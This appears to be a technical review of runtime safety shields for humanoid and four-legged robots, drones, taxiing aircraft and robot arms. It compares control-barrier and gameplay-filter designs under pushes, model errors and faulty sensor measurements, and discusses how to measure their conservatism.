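Most industrial machines have a stop button that makes them safe. IEC 60204-1, the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power immediately, braking first and then cutting it, and braking with the power left on. Cutting the power to a standing humanoid makes it fall. The second kind of stop is possible if the robot sits or kneels before the power is cut, but it needs working balance control until it is down, and a fault in that control may be the reason for stopping.

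Freezing the joints may not keep a robot upright either. Lee and colleagues had TOCABI stand on its left foot for ten seconds with the right foot raised 15 centimetres. It stayed up while a controller calculated the joint torques needed for balance. When they removed those torques and left the motors to hold their commanded positions, the robot fell.

A four-legged robot can reach a stable position more easily than a humanoid can. Nguyen and colleagues used a crouch on all four feet as the safe set for their gameplay filter, so the shield's backup manoeuvre can end there, with a simple position controller holding the crouch. In pulling tests on a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40, the crouch withstood between 140 and 174 newtons, depending on the direction of the pull. A humanoid shield built on the same switching rule would need a similar stable position that the robot could reach from mid-stride,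 and kneeling is an obvious candidate. A designer could instead accept the fall and try to soften it, but that does little to protect a person standing underneath.

ISO 25785-1, an international standard for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, was still in draft in 2025. Such a standard could help shield designers most by defining what counts as a stop. Without a shared definition, one manufacturer can treat a controlled kneel as the safe state while another uses standing still, and their test results would not be comparable.

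### Two ways to model the robot

Engineers disagree about how much of a robot's legs and balance a shield should model. One group treats the robot as a point moving over the floor and leaves legs and balance to a separate walking controller. The shield adjusts only the requested walking velocity. Yang and colleagues, who built SHIELD this way, argue that limits on position are easier to state and understand than limits on joint torques. The user can also change the position limits without retraining the walking controller, and the shield doesn't need access to that controller's inner workings.

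Nguyen and colleagues object that shields modeling the robot as a single point work only near a stable gait. They argue that once a shove knocks the robot out of that gait, it no longer moves as the model predicts, and safety depends entirely on how well the walking controller recovers. Their own shield instead simulates the trunk and every joint.

The two groups mostly test against different failures. Shields with point models have prevented collisions, while those with full models have prevented falls. Preventing one can conflict with preventing the other. If someone shoves a humanoid towards a table, it may need to step towards the table to stay upright, but a shield that models the robot as a point will direct the walking controller to move away from it.

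### SHIELD on the Unitree G1

The G1 that Yang and colleagues used is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 40 kilograms. In the tests it relied on its own sensors, using a laser scanner to locate obstacles and a camera unit to track its position. The shield adjusted the velocity command 100 times a second and updated its learned estimate of the gap between commanded and actual motion a little less than once a second.

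The researchers tested two walking controllers, one supplied by Unitree and one they had trained in simulation. Each needed its own recording of walking. This supports the claim that the shield can work with a controller whose internals are unknown, but only after new data is collected. Correcting for the learned gap made the robot follow a fixed sequence of velocity commands noticeably better.

In the indoor tests, a path planner guided the robot past fixed obstacles. The shield treated each obstacle as a cylinder 0.3 metres in radius and kept the robot's centre a further 0.38 metres away. A run succeeded if the robot got past without touching anything. Without a shield, the robot did not reliably avoid contact because it strayed from the planned path, which was itself clear.

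The most useful comparison was with an ordinary barrier shield that assumed the robot moved exactly as commanded. Depending on its setting, this shield either let the robot hit the obstacle or made it take almost twice as long to reach the goal. *Towards Dynamical Safety on Humanoids with Stochastic Controllers with SHIELD*, a shorter account of the work by Yang, Werner and colleagues, gives the cautious setting as 0.99, meaning that the margin could shrink by only 1% per step. With SHIELD, the robot avoided contact both with that obstacle and in tests with several obstacles, and the shield became cautious only where the risk required it.

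The outdoor tests were closer to a demonstration. A person with a joystick either steered the robot straight at pedestrians or left it standing until somebody came too close. The robot avoided the people in both cases.

These results are a good reason to model the tracking error, but they are weak evidence of a failure rate. Yang and colleagues describe the outcomes without counting runs, so the results can't be compared with the probability that the shield is supposed to enforce. Nobody pushed the robot during the tests, and the safety margin measured only horizontal distance from obstacles, so a G1 that fell over in an empty room would still count as safe.

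### A whole-body shield on TOCABI

Lee and colleagues' design comes between the two approaches. Its model includes every joint, but no masses or forces. It assumes that each joint moves at the commanded speed, apart from a bounded error:

dq/dt = v + d

where q lists the joint angles, v the commanded speeds and d the error. A planner proposes joint speeds for the task, and the shield changes them as little as possible to keep the joints within their limits, the limbs from hitting one another or nearby objects, and the hands within reach. A third layer turns the result into torques that respect friction and keep the feet planted. The whole process runs 2,000 times a second.

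The shield adds the |a|²/ε margin from input-to-state safety. For a robot at rest, this margin creates a buffer of

|a|²/(αε)

between the robot and the limit, where a measures how strongly the joint speeds affect the distance to it. Raising either α or ε makes the buffer smaller.

To test the design in simulation, Lee and colleagues made every part of the robot 20% heavier without giving the controller this information. They then commanded hand movements that would pass through the torso and sideways steps that would bring the feet together. The shield prevented both collisions. Without it, the hand sank more than five centimetres into the torso and the feet overlapped by more than three.

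They repeated the hand movement with different shields and settings, and counted what share of the original collisions remained:

| Shield | Collisions remaining |
|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier on joint speeds | About 50% at every setting |
| Barrier on joint accelerations, inside the torque layer | About 50% on average |
| Barrier on joint speeds with the extra margin, ε = 10 | None for α up to 30, some from 35 upwards |

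The shield in the second row used the equations for the whole body, including its masses, and still let through about half the collisions. The speed-based shield without a margin did no better, so the margin made the difference. A full model with the wrong masses also needs an allowance for error. Above α = 30, the commands began to jitter near the limits and collisions returned.

The controller's model used a mass of 96 kilograms for the real robot, about 6% below the measured 102. During the one-legged test, the commands would have moved both hands beyond their permitted reach of 62 centimetres from the shoulder, but the shield kept them within it. The torque layer kept the robot balanced. Without that layer, the robot would have lost its balance however well the shield controlled the hands.

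In a second test, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset used the robot to move paper cups past a small box. With ε = 30, the operator steered the robot's hand towards the box four times, and the shield kept them apart each time. With ε = 50, the margin went negative in all three attempts. The spheres representing the hand and the box overlapped by up to eight centimetres, although the box's sphere was larger than the box itself.

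The shield's safety therefore depended on one hand-tuned number. The theory gives the size of the violation for a known disturbance, but Lee and colleagues did not start from a measured bound on d. They followed a practical rule of starting with small values of α and ε and raising them until the robot performed well enough. Seven attempts with one obstacle are too few to show that the chosen value would suffice for faster movements or a heavier load. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may still lose its balance on uneven or slippery ground, and they did not test it with pushes.

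### Pulling on four-legged robots

The strongest evidence from physical tests with outside forces comes from Nguyen and colleagues. They trained their gameplay filter in simulation, on flat ground, against an opponent that could apply up to 50 newtons anywhere on the robot's trunk. The robot failed if any part other than a foot touched the ground. They then pulled the real robot with a rope while it walked and recorded the force 1,000 times a second.

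The task controller for the S40 was a hand-written gait with little resistance to pulls. The experiment compared this gait on its own with the same gait under each of two shields. One shield simulated a three-second match against the trained opponent, and the other used only the critic.

| Test on the S40 | Simulated matches | Critic only | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
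| Pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Pulls withstood, up to about 55 N | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Lowest peak force in a failed run | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Uneven ground: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Uneven ground: average time to goal | 41 s | 34 s | 16 s |

With simulated matches, every fall happened in a run where the force had exceeded the 50-newton bound. This is consistent with the intended guarantee but far from proof of it, because a person pulled the robot by hand and was unlikely to find the worst moment and direction. In simulation, an opponent trained to beat the shield cut its safe rate to 3%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against close comparisons between methods here because they could not repeat the same pulls exactly.

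The uneven ground had a 15-degree slope along one edge and two mounds of memory foam, 5 and 15 centimetres high. The shield's simulator included none of these features. If the two shields had been equally good, a gap as wide as ten safe runs to five would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The result suggests that a shield trained against pushes can also help on unfamiliar ground, perhaps because pushes and uneven ground disturb the robot in similar ways. It doesn't show that the shield would handle ice or a missing step. The robot also took two and a half times as long as in the successful unshielded runs.

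Nguyen and colleagues then moved the method to a Unitree Go2, replacing the robot model and adding foot-contact signals but leaving the training settings unchanged. The shield kept the robot upright in eight of ten runs, including all five in which the pulls stayed within 50 newtons. Both failures occurred in runs with peaks above 104 newtons, but the robot stayed upright in one run with a pull of 215 newtons. The simulations ran on a separate computer that communicated with the robot by radio about 3.5 times a second. They used a single processor core, so the researchers expect an onboard version to be about as fast.

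Wang and colleagues ran a similar rope test on a four-legged robot to see whether MAGICS improves on earlier adversarial training such as ISAACS. Both controllers had trained in simulation with forces of up to 50 newtons. The MAGICS controller withstood changing pulls from several angles, while the baseline failed under weaker ones. This fits their simulations, in which stronger opponents produced stronger controllers, but the comparison is rough because the pulls were applied by hand.

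### Switching late or correcting early

A simulation by Oh and colleagues suggests that the way a shield intervenes can matter as much as its model. A Go2 robot walked while an opponent pushed its trunk with up to 50 newtons of force. One shield waited to switch to a backup controller until the critic predicted that the proposed command would leave the safe set. The other, a robust Q-CBF, corrected the commands gradually. Both used networks trained in the same kind of game.

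| Shield | Safe rate over 50 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Late switching | 38% |
| Robust Q-CBF | 100% |

For late switching to work, the critic must locate the edge of the safe set precisely. With even a small error, the backup takes over too late to save the robot. The switching shield also alternated rapidly between the two controllers, which often kept the robot from making progress. The Q-CBF made much smaller changes, and the robot kept walking.

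Even with no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. A more serious concern is that all three versions faced the same trained opponent, which the Q-CBF also uses to predict the worst disturbance, so it was tested against exactly the pushes it had prepared for. A fair test would train a new opponent against each shield, as Nguyen and colleagues did for theirs. The simulation also had no radio delays or errors in the measured state, either of which could make an early correction less accurate.

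In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh and colleagues moved their gap-jumping test from simulation to a real Go2. The task controller walked the robot towards the gap. The shield altered the controller's commands so that the robot built up speed, crouched, jumped, landed on the far side and stayed on its feet. In simulation, a shield that required only a safe arrival got the robot across, but the robot then fell.

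The successful design first finds the states on the far side of the gap from which the robot can stay safe for good, then looks for a way to reach one of them. To cross the gap, the robot has to leave the ground and land again, which a model of a moving point cannot represent. The jump is therefore good evidence that a full-dynamics shield need not keep the robot close to a steady walk. It is weaker evidence about resistance to pushes, since the main difficulty was the jump.

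### Training the walker to resist pushes

A simpler option is to train the walking policy to withstand disturbances and leave out the shield, as in HAFO (2025), a controller for humanoids. A shield may seem unnecessary if the policy can recover from any likely push.

In the Go2 tests, Nguyen and colleagues also tried the robot's production walking controller without a shield. It stayed up in seven of ten runs, including all five in which the pull stayed within the 50-newton bound. The shielded hand-written gait stayed up in eight of ten. In the successful runs, the pulls peaked at an average of 24 newtons for the production controller and 42 for the shielded gait, so the shield may have a real advantage. But telling a true 70% success rate from a true 80% would take about 290 runs of each.

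The shield clearly rescued a poor gait. Without the shield, the same gait fell in every run on the Go2, once under a pull of only 15 newtons. The benefit should be smaller for a company that already has a robust walking policy.

The way a controller is trained affects how strong a pull the robot can withstand. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by pulling the S40 with a rope under several controllers. With a controller trained against random disturbances, the robot withstood 43 to 72 newtons, depending on direction. With one trained against an opponent, it withstood 100 to 150 newtons. The measured range for the complete backup, which combines the opponent-trained controller with the fixed crouch, was only 59 to 99 newtons. However, some figures in this test are lower limits because the robot moved with the rope and the testers could not pull harder.

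The choice is partly about when to use a controller trained to resist pushes. HAFO uses one all the time, while a gameplay filter keeps one in reserve and lets another controller do the walking. A policy that can absorb a hard shove may still obey an instruction to walk off a platform, so a designer can place a shield above it to check the commands it receives.

### The test that humanoids still need

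Together with the runs of a real Unitree GO2 on a slippery ramp in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, these shield tests leave a conspicuous gap in the humanoid column:

| Disturbance | Humanoids | Four-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect response to walking commands | Real G1 | Real GO2 on the slippery ramp |
| Wrong mass in the model | 6% on the real TOCABI, 20% in simulation | Not tested |
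| Pushes or pulls | Not tested | Real S40 and Go2, and simulations |
| Ground missing from the model | Not tested systematically | Real S40 on foam and a slope |
| People walking nearby | Real G1 | Not tested |

The results from four-legged robots may not carry over to humanoids, so it would be unwise to use them to fill the gap. The best of those results rely on a crouch that the robot can reach quickly and hold against a strong pull, and nobody has shown an equivalent for a humanoid in mid-stride. Scaling the forces by weight would not account for the much smaller base of a humanoid standing on one foot.

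A suitable experiment would put a humanoid on a slack safety line and push it with a machine that delivers measured shoves. The testers would state the largest shove in advance, vary the direction and timing within the stride, and repeat the same sequence for every controller. They would compare an ordinary walking policy with one trained like HAFO, testing each with no shield, with a point-model shield and with a full-dynamics shield. Some shoves should send the robot towards an obstacle, and others should hit it while it is trying to stop. The testers should count falls and collisions separately, because a shield could reduce one by causing more of the other.

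If a robot withstands about 60 shoves without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate for that set of shoves is below 5%. They should then increase the force until each robot fails, and use part of the session to search for the timing and direction that make it fall most easily.

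## Whether a shield holds when its own measurements are wrong

After a push, the shield can measure the new state and correct for it at the next step. A measurement error is harder to correct because the shield relies on the faulty measurement to choose its response. The earlier proofs show that a machine stays safe if each command passes a test at the machine's true state x. A shield with a faulty sensor applies the test at its estimate x̂ instead, so the proofs no longer guarantee safety.

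The shield on the robot driving at a wall allows an approach speed of twice the distance h. If the sensor reads 30 centimetres too far, the shield sends u = −2(h + 0.3), and the robot comes to rest 30 centimetres past the wall, where the reading is zero. Raising the barrier's constant α from 2 to 10 reduces the violation caused by a steady push, but not this one, because the robot still stops where the reading is zero. A disturbance observer doesn't help either, because measured and predicted motion still agree under a constant sensor offset.

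### The simplest repair

Suppose engineers know the state to within e, and the margin function h changes by at most L per unit of state. Then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L·|x − x̂| ≥ h(x̂) − L·e

If the shield keeps the estimated margin h(x̂) at or above L·e, the true margin is never negative. For the robot, L is 1 and e is 0.3 metres, so the robot has to stop when the sensor reads 30 centimetres.

L matters more when h depends on speed. For the car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, h is the distance to the wall minus v²/16. An error of 1 metre per second in v changes h by about v/8 metres, which is 2.5 metres at a top speed of 20 metres per second. With errors of up to 0.3 metres in distance and 0.5 metres per second in speed, the car needs a margin of 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.55 metres. At 4 metres per second, about 0.55 metres would be enough, but a designer who uses a single L has to base it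 on the steepest slope and keep the 1.55-metre margin at every speed.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that some command can keep h(x̂) above L·e. The estimate may also jump when a new measurement arrives, whatever the command.

### Measurement-robust barrier functions

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, built the error into the barrier condition. Write the rate of change of h as p(x) + a(x)·u, where p is the part that doesn't depend on the command. A measurement-robust barrier function requires

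p(x̂) + a(x̂)·u + αh(x̂) ≥ e·(L_p + L_h + L_a·|u|)

L_p, L_h and L_a are the fastest rates at which p, αh and a change with the state. The right-hand side bounds how much the measurement error can inflate the left-hand side. It grows with |u| because misjudging a command's effect does more harm when the command is strong. For the robot, p is zero and a is constant, so the condition becomes u ≥ −α(h(x̂) − e), which is the same L·e margin as before.

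Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. A stronger command adds at most |a|·|u| to the left-hand side but adds e·L_a·|u| to the right. If e is larger than |a|/L_a, a stronger command makes the condition harder to satisfy, so it can be satisfied only where the machine would be safe with no command. A barrier function that is valid for perfect measurements may therefore not be measurement-robust.

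Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures to estimate its position and tilt from camera images. The Segway left its safe set with an ordinary barrier and stayed inside with a robust one designed for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above that bound.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) drove a real Segway at 1 metre per second towards a line two metres from its starting point. They compared its camera-based position with motion-capture data and set e to 0.4 metres. With h = 2 − x, the L·e rule would keep the estimated position below 1.6 metres. The Segway crossed the line under an ordinary shield, although its estimated position did not. Neither crossed it under the robust shield.

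Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, instead treat a measurement error as an error in the command. The shield sends the command for x̂ when it should send the one for x. If its command changes by at most K per unit of state, the two commands differ by at most K·e. For the robot, K is 2, so an error of 0.3 metres acts like a push of up to 0.6 metres per second. The shield can then add a margin of γ₁|a| + γ₂|a|² to the barrier condition. With this margin, the machine stays in the original safe set as long as K·e is no more than γ₁, and in a somewhat larger set if K·e exceeds γ₁.

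Large constants add margin, but they make the command more sensitive to the estimate, which raises K and can reduce the error that the shield tolerates. They can also make the shield too cautious. With both constants at 2 and an error of 0.1, a simulated robot in a corridor stayed near the centre instead of following its path.

### GUARDIAN

The shield of Nanayakkara and colleagues can run without a bound on the error, but engineers need one to work out exactly what any of these methods guarantees. Such a bound is hard to supply when a neural network estimates the state from images. A small change to an image may hardly affect the estimate in one place and shift it a long way in another. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, describe a shield that computes a new bound for every image, including images that someone has deliberately altered. It assumes that no pixel value is wrong by more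 than a known amount ε, and works as follows:

1. Neural network verification software calculates guaranteed limits on the network's output over every image within ε of the one received.
2. The shield widens these limits by the network's ordinary error, which engineers measure after training. The result is a box of states that contains the true one.
3. For the proposed command, it calculates where every state in the box could go in one step under the worst disturbance. It looks up the value V of the safety game at each of these states, which reachability analysis has computed in advance on a grid.
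4. If the lowest value is zero or more, it sends the command. Otherwise it sends the command that makes the lowest value as high as possible.

The safety proof covers machines with a single command variable, such as a steering angle. It assumes that, near the edge of the safe set, changing the command in one direction improves safety for every state in the box. The shield can then apply the strongest command in that direction, which corrects the true state at least as much as necessary. This works even if part of the box lies outside the safe set. The box has to be small enough for the assumption to hold, and the shield can check this only while it runs.

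The main test used a flight simulator, in which an aircraft guided by 8-by-16-pixel images taxied at 5 metres per second and had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. When the images were altered (ε = 0.021), the aircraft left the runway without a shield but stayed on it with GUARDIAN. Each decision took 0.032 seconds, within the control step of 0.1 seconds.

Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths that the aircraft might have taken, given the same images. All stayed on the runway, although the box of possible states extended past the runway's edge between 233 and 236 metres along. No command could keep the whole box on the runway there, so the shield ordered a full right turn, which moved every possible state in the safe direction. These paths support the theorem, but they all come from one sequence of images, so they don't count as 100,000 separate attacks.

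The comparison with earlier methods used a simulated system that had to keep one variable, x, between −1 and 1. The sensor was much less informative at the lower limit. By the published formula, a reading error of 0.1 shifts the estimate of x by about 0.4 near −1 but only about 0.02 near 1.

| Shield | Reading error of 0.1 | Reading error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust barrier | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | Sometimes finds no valid command |
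| Robust barrier of Nanayakkara and colleagues | Safe, but equally cautious at both limits | Guarantee covers only a wider range |
| The same, adjusting its margin as it runs | Crosses the lower limit | Guarantee covers only a wider range |
| GUARDIAN | Safe | Safe |

This example suits GUARDIAN because there is one command and the safe direction is obvious near either limit. GUARDIAN's guarantee would fail only if the box reached both limits at once.

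### When the possible states call for opposite commands

GUARDIAN's assumption fails when an obstacle is straight ahead and the robot may be slightly left or slightly right of its centre, because one possible state calls for a left turn and the other for a right turn. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, tested GUARDIAN on this problem and found that some robots collided with the obstacle and others never got past it. GUARDIAN also could not handle their drone model, whose 12 state variables are too many for a grid.

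Their alternative takes the worst case over the box only for the part of the barrier condition that doesn't involve the command. For the command's effect, it trusts the estimate, which lets the robot commit to one side. This can be wrong, but a quick calculation afterwards can often certify that the chosen command is safe for the whole box. A second version replaces the worst-case search with a neural network, which is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee. These are the results for the drone over 1,000 runs at the higher of two published error levels:

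| Shield | Unsafe runs | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
| Robust barrier, stronger setting | 3.8% | 0% | 0.6 ms |
| Barrier that must hold for the whole box | 0% | 2% | 45 ms |
| Worst case for the uncommanded part only | 0% | 0% | 2.3 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.6 ms |

The researchers then tested the learned version on a real Unitree Go2. The robot tracked its position with its own sensors, which underestimated the distance walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. With the learned shield, the robot passed two obstacles safely in all ten runs, compared with seven of ten with an ordinary barrier. If the shields were equally good, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 21% of the time, so the simulations are stronger evidence.

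### Small aircraft with degraded satellite navigation

A shield can also use its worst-case estimate to correct what the task controller receives. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares this with ordinary shielding in a simulation of about 65 delivery drones in city traffic. A learned policy kept the drones apart by making each one slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Buildings or deliberate interference can corrupt satellite positioning, so the simulation made other drones seem further away than they were.

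Both methods first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the assumed measurement error. One then checked the policy's command against a barrier condition and replaced the command if it failed. The other gave the policy the dangerous situation as its input and used whatever command it chose. Replacing commands made almost no difference to safety, but correcting the input worked well. The table gives the average number of near-collisions per run, where a near-collision means two drones came within 100 metres of each other. The correction assumed position errors of up to 42 metres in each direction.

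| Largest position error | Uncorrected input | Corrected input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres. The drones also slowed down earlier and more often, even in encounters that didn't require it. Zongo and Wei expect this to lengthen flights and reduce the traffic the airspace can carry, but they did not measure either effect. With accurate navigation, the correction also quadrupled near-collisions (first row).

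Zongo and Wei attribute the difference between the methods to their time horizons. The barrier condition used a one-second horizon, while the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and overriding the policy interrupted those manoeuvres. The barrier was also hand-designed and added after training, so the result doesn't show that correcting inputs is always better. Correcting the input does not by itself guarantee safety, which depends on how the policy responds. They also assumed that the drones' headings were accurate.

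### Whether a larger disturbance bound is enough

Nguyen and colleagues, who designed the gameplay filter, argue that a shield can tolerate moderate measurement errors if engineers enlarge both the failure set and the disturbance bound. They leave larger errors, such as those from sensor faults or hidden objects, to shields that account for the information the robot has. The theorem of Nanayakkara and colleagues supports their claim about moderate errors, because it turns a measurement error into a bounded disturbance of the command.

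Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, make the case for separate treatment. They argue that a fixed margin may be too small at some moments and needlessly large at others, because the uncertainty changes as the machine moves. Their shield includes the estimate and its uncertainty in the state of the safety game. The opponent can choose how each new measurement shifts the estimate, and the failure set grows with the current uncertainty. In three simulated tasks, they compared it with shields that added a fixed margin for either the typical or the largest uncertainty. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision:

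| Task | No margin | Fixed, typical | Fixed, largest | Changing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading a pursuer | 24–30% | 7–11% | 4–7% | 0.1–2.5% |
| Drone passing an obstacle | 71% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Car driving away from its navigation beacon | 61% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

For the drone and the car, the larger fixed margin was just as safe but more intrusive. It changed the drone's commands by 23% more in total and intervened in 49% of the car's time steps, compared with 29%. In the pursuit, neither fixed margin was enough to prevent collisions, because corrections to the estimate gradually used up the margin. The new shield avoided most of those collisions but intervened in at least 91% of runs. It guarantees a 98.9% chance of being safe at any one moment in the pursuit, not over a whole run, and only if the estimator's stated uncertainty is correct.

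The fixed-margin shields in the pursuit enlarged only the unsafe set and left the jumps in the estimate out of the game. Nguyen and colleagues would also enlarge the disturbance bound. Paudel and Borquez did not test a shield with both changes, so the pursuit results don't refute Nguyen and colleagues.

A larger bound is reasonable when the error has a firm limit that varies little and nearby states require similar commands. The robot at the wall meets both conditions, and the two treatments give it the same shield. If the error varies widely, a single bound is still safe but more cautious than necessary. In GUARDIAN's one-variable example, it would impose a margin of about 0.4 at the upper limit, where 0.02 would be enough.

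An obstacle straight ahead is a more serious problem for this approach. A tiny measurement error can change the command from full left to full right, so the equivalent disturbance is as large as the command. No controller can be sure of overcoming a disturbance that strong, so the shield needs a rule for choosing a side.

If a sensor has failed or someone controls its output, there may be no useful e. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, address deliberate corruption of a drone's sensors by working out which states are plausible and then choosing the safe command closest to the proposed one. They report that this kept drones safe in simulation and hardware tests. Auto GCAS takes a simpler approach and forbids automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, which is reasonable only if a pilot is there to fly the aircraft.

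## What protection costs, and how shields should be compared

Most methods for handling gusts, pushes and faulty sensors make a shield act earlier or more often, which leaves the machine less free to do its job. Engineers disagree about how to limit this interference, and they often measure it in ways that make shields hard to compare.

### Waiting for the last safe moment

A late shield doesn't change the task controller's commands until the machine reaches the edge of the safe set, then gives full control to the backup. Because it allows every command that keeps the machine inside that set, no other shield protecting the same set can allow more. An early shield, such as one built on a control barrier function, starts restricting commands before the machine reaches the edge, so it rules out some commands that would have been safe.

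A shield can protect the robot without slowing it much. Suppose a task controller drives the robot towards the wall at 1 metre per second from two metres away. With a late shield, the robot gets within 10 centimetres of the wall in 1.9 seconds. It takes 2.3 seconds with a barrier that limits its approach speed, in metres per second, to twice its distance from the wall in metres.

People who share control with a shield may prefer gradual corrections to last-moment overrides. *Safety with Agency* reports a study in which 83 people drove in a detailed racing simulator. They felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied with the gradual shield, which was at least as safe. But the study is weak evidence against late intervention in rare emergencies. A racing driver is near the limit at every sharp bend and triggers the shield constantly, while a fighter pilot may never trigger Auto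 GCAS.

Late shields are also prone to chattering, the rapid switching of control between the task controller and the backup. Suppose the robot's backup retreats at 1 metre per second and the shield decides ten times a second. When the robot is 5 centimetres from the wall, another step forward would take it across, so the backup moves it back to 15 centimetres. A step forward is now safe, so the task controller returns the robot to 5 centimetres. The command reverses ten times a second and the robot makes no progress. Gradual designs can oscillate too, as the F-16 did when it bobbed near its altitude limits.

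### How late switching magnifies errors

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a learned safety value overstates the remaining room by one metre, a shield that brakes as late as possible starts braking 24 metres from a wall, and the car hits it at 4 metres per second. A barrier shield with the same error and α = 1 starts slowing the car about 44 metres from the wall, which reduces the impact speed to roughly 2.4 metres per second but doesn't prevent the collision.

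A late shield also lets the task controller bring the machine to the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the learned value can cause an unsafe state to be rated safe. In the race-car tests of ISAACS, Hsu and colleagues found that their critic wrongly rated states as safe only 1.4% of the time, but a shield that relied on the sign of the critic's value kept the car safe in just 94% of runs. These runs were deliberately hard. They started from 395 states in which the task controller alone would have failed, and the car faced the worst disturbance computed on a grid.

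Requiring the value to exceed 0.05 instead of zero raised the safe rate to 100%. This threshold is a simple fix for late switching, but Hsu and colleagues warn that it has to be tuned by hand, which is difficult before deployment.

In the best-known comparison, by Oh and colleagues, late switching kept a simulated four-legged robot safe in 38% of runs and gradual correction kept it safe in 100%. The late shield's threshold of zero complicates the comparison. That shield also replaced the whole command, while the gradual one changed it as little as possible. The result therefore favours the gradual shield as a whole, but it doesn't show whether acting earlier or changing less made the difference.

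Researchers could separate these effects by adjusting β in the gradual shield, which requires the next safety value to be at least a fraction β of the present one. At β = 0, the shield allows every command that stays in the safe set, as a late shield does, but still makes the smallest possible correction when it intervenes. As β approaches 1, it allows less and less decrease in the safety value. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a similar parameter in a shield for a robot hand.

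### Measuring conservatism

The usual measure of a shield's conservatism is its intervention rate, the share of time steps in which it changes the command. Hsu and colleagues reported this rate alongside the safe rate. Their strictest shield, which checked a whole tube of possible paths, was safe in every run but intervened more often than the exact solution required. They called the added conservatism "moderate". Nguyen and colleagues, who included all three researchers from the earlier paper, later called it "significant" and put the override rate at about five times that of a least-restrictive shield. Because these descriptions differ, readers need the rate itself to compare shields.

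Even the number can mislead. These are the figures for the robot held at the wall, first by the chattering shield and then by the barrier:

| Measure | Switching shield | Barrier shield |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps changed | 50% | 100% |
| Average change to the command | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Jump in the command between steps | 2 m/s | Almost none |

The chattering shield looks half as intrusive when measured by intervention rate. The average correction doesn't distinguish the two shields, and the problem is visible only in the last row.

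A shield can intervene less often without protecting less. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) compared shields for simulated car-following over 2,400 runs each. A shield that adapted its margin to recent prediction errors was safe in 94.3% of runs and changed 6.63% of commands, compared with 74.4% and 8.11% for an ordinary barrier. The adaptive shield's corrections were slightly larger and its ride was rougher, with a high-end jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of 3.24 metres per second cubed, against 2.64. A worst-case barrier was safer than either, at 99.0%, with a jerk of 3.03, so reporting only the first two shields would have left out the adaptive shield's strongest competitor.

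The intervention rate also depends on the task controller. A shield that constantly overrides an aggressive controller may never override a cautious one, so a comparison has to use the same task controller for every shield.

### A robot arm that must not knock things over

A test on robot arms shows how much a single success rate can leave out. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) shielded a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policy was good at reaching its target but often disturbed other objects on the way.

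The shield works without retraining the policy. It represents the hazard as an ellipsoid fitted to camera and depth images. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and a barrier condition keeps each one away from the hazard. As the hazard moves, the software tracks points on it in the camera image and shifts its ellipsoid to match.

Agarwal and Raghunathan ran 624 simulated episodes in each of six conditions, with the hazard still, circling, shuttling or moving away. On average, the shield cut collisions from 65.62% to 27.27% of episodes and raised safe completion from 29.35% to 50.43%. Task success fell from 62.93% to 61.38%. The drop was not statistically significant, but the test also failed to show that the two rates were equivalent to within three percentage points.

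The published rates are enough to work out all four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |
| Task completed, with a collision | 33.58% | 10.95% |
| Task failed, with a collision | 32.04% | 16.32% |
| Task failed, no collision | 5.03% | 22.30% |

Safe failures more than quadrupled, while total failures hardly changed. The shield mostly made failures harmless and prevented collisions in more of the successful runs. This is a clear improvement for a robot near glassware, but a factory that loses money whenever the arm stalls would also care about the last row.

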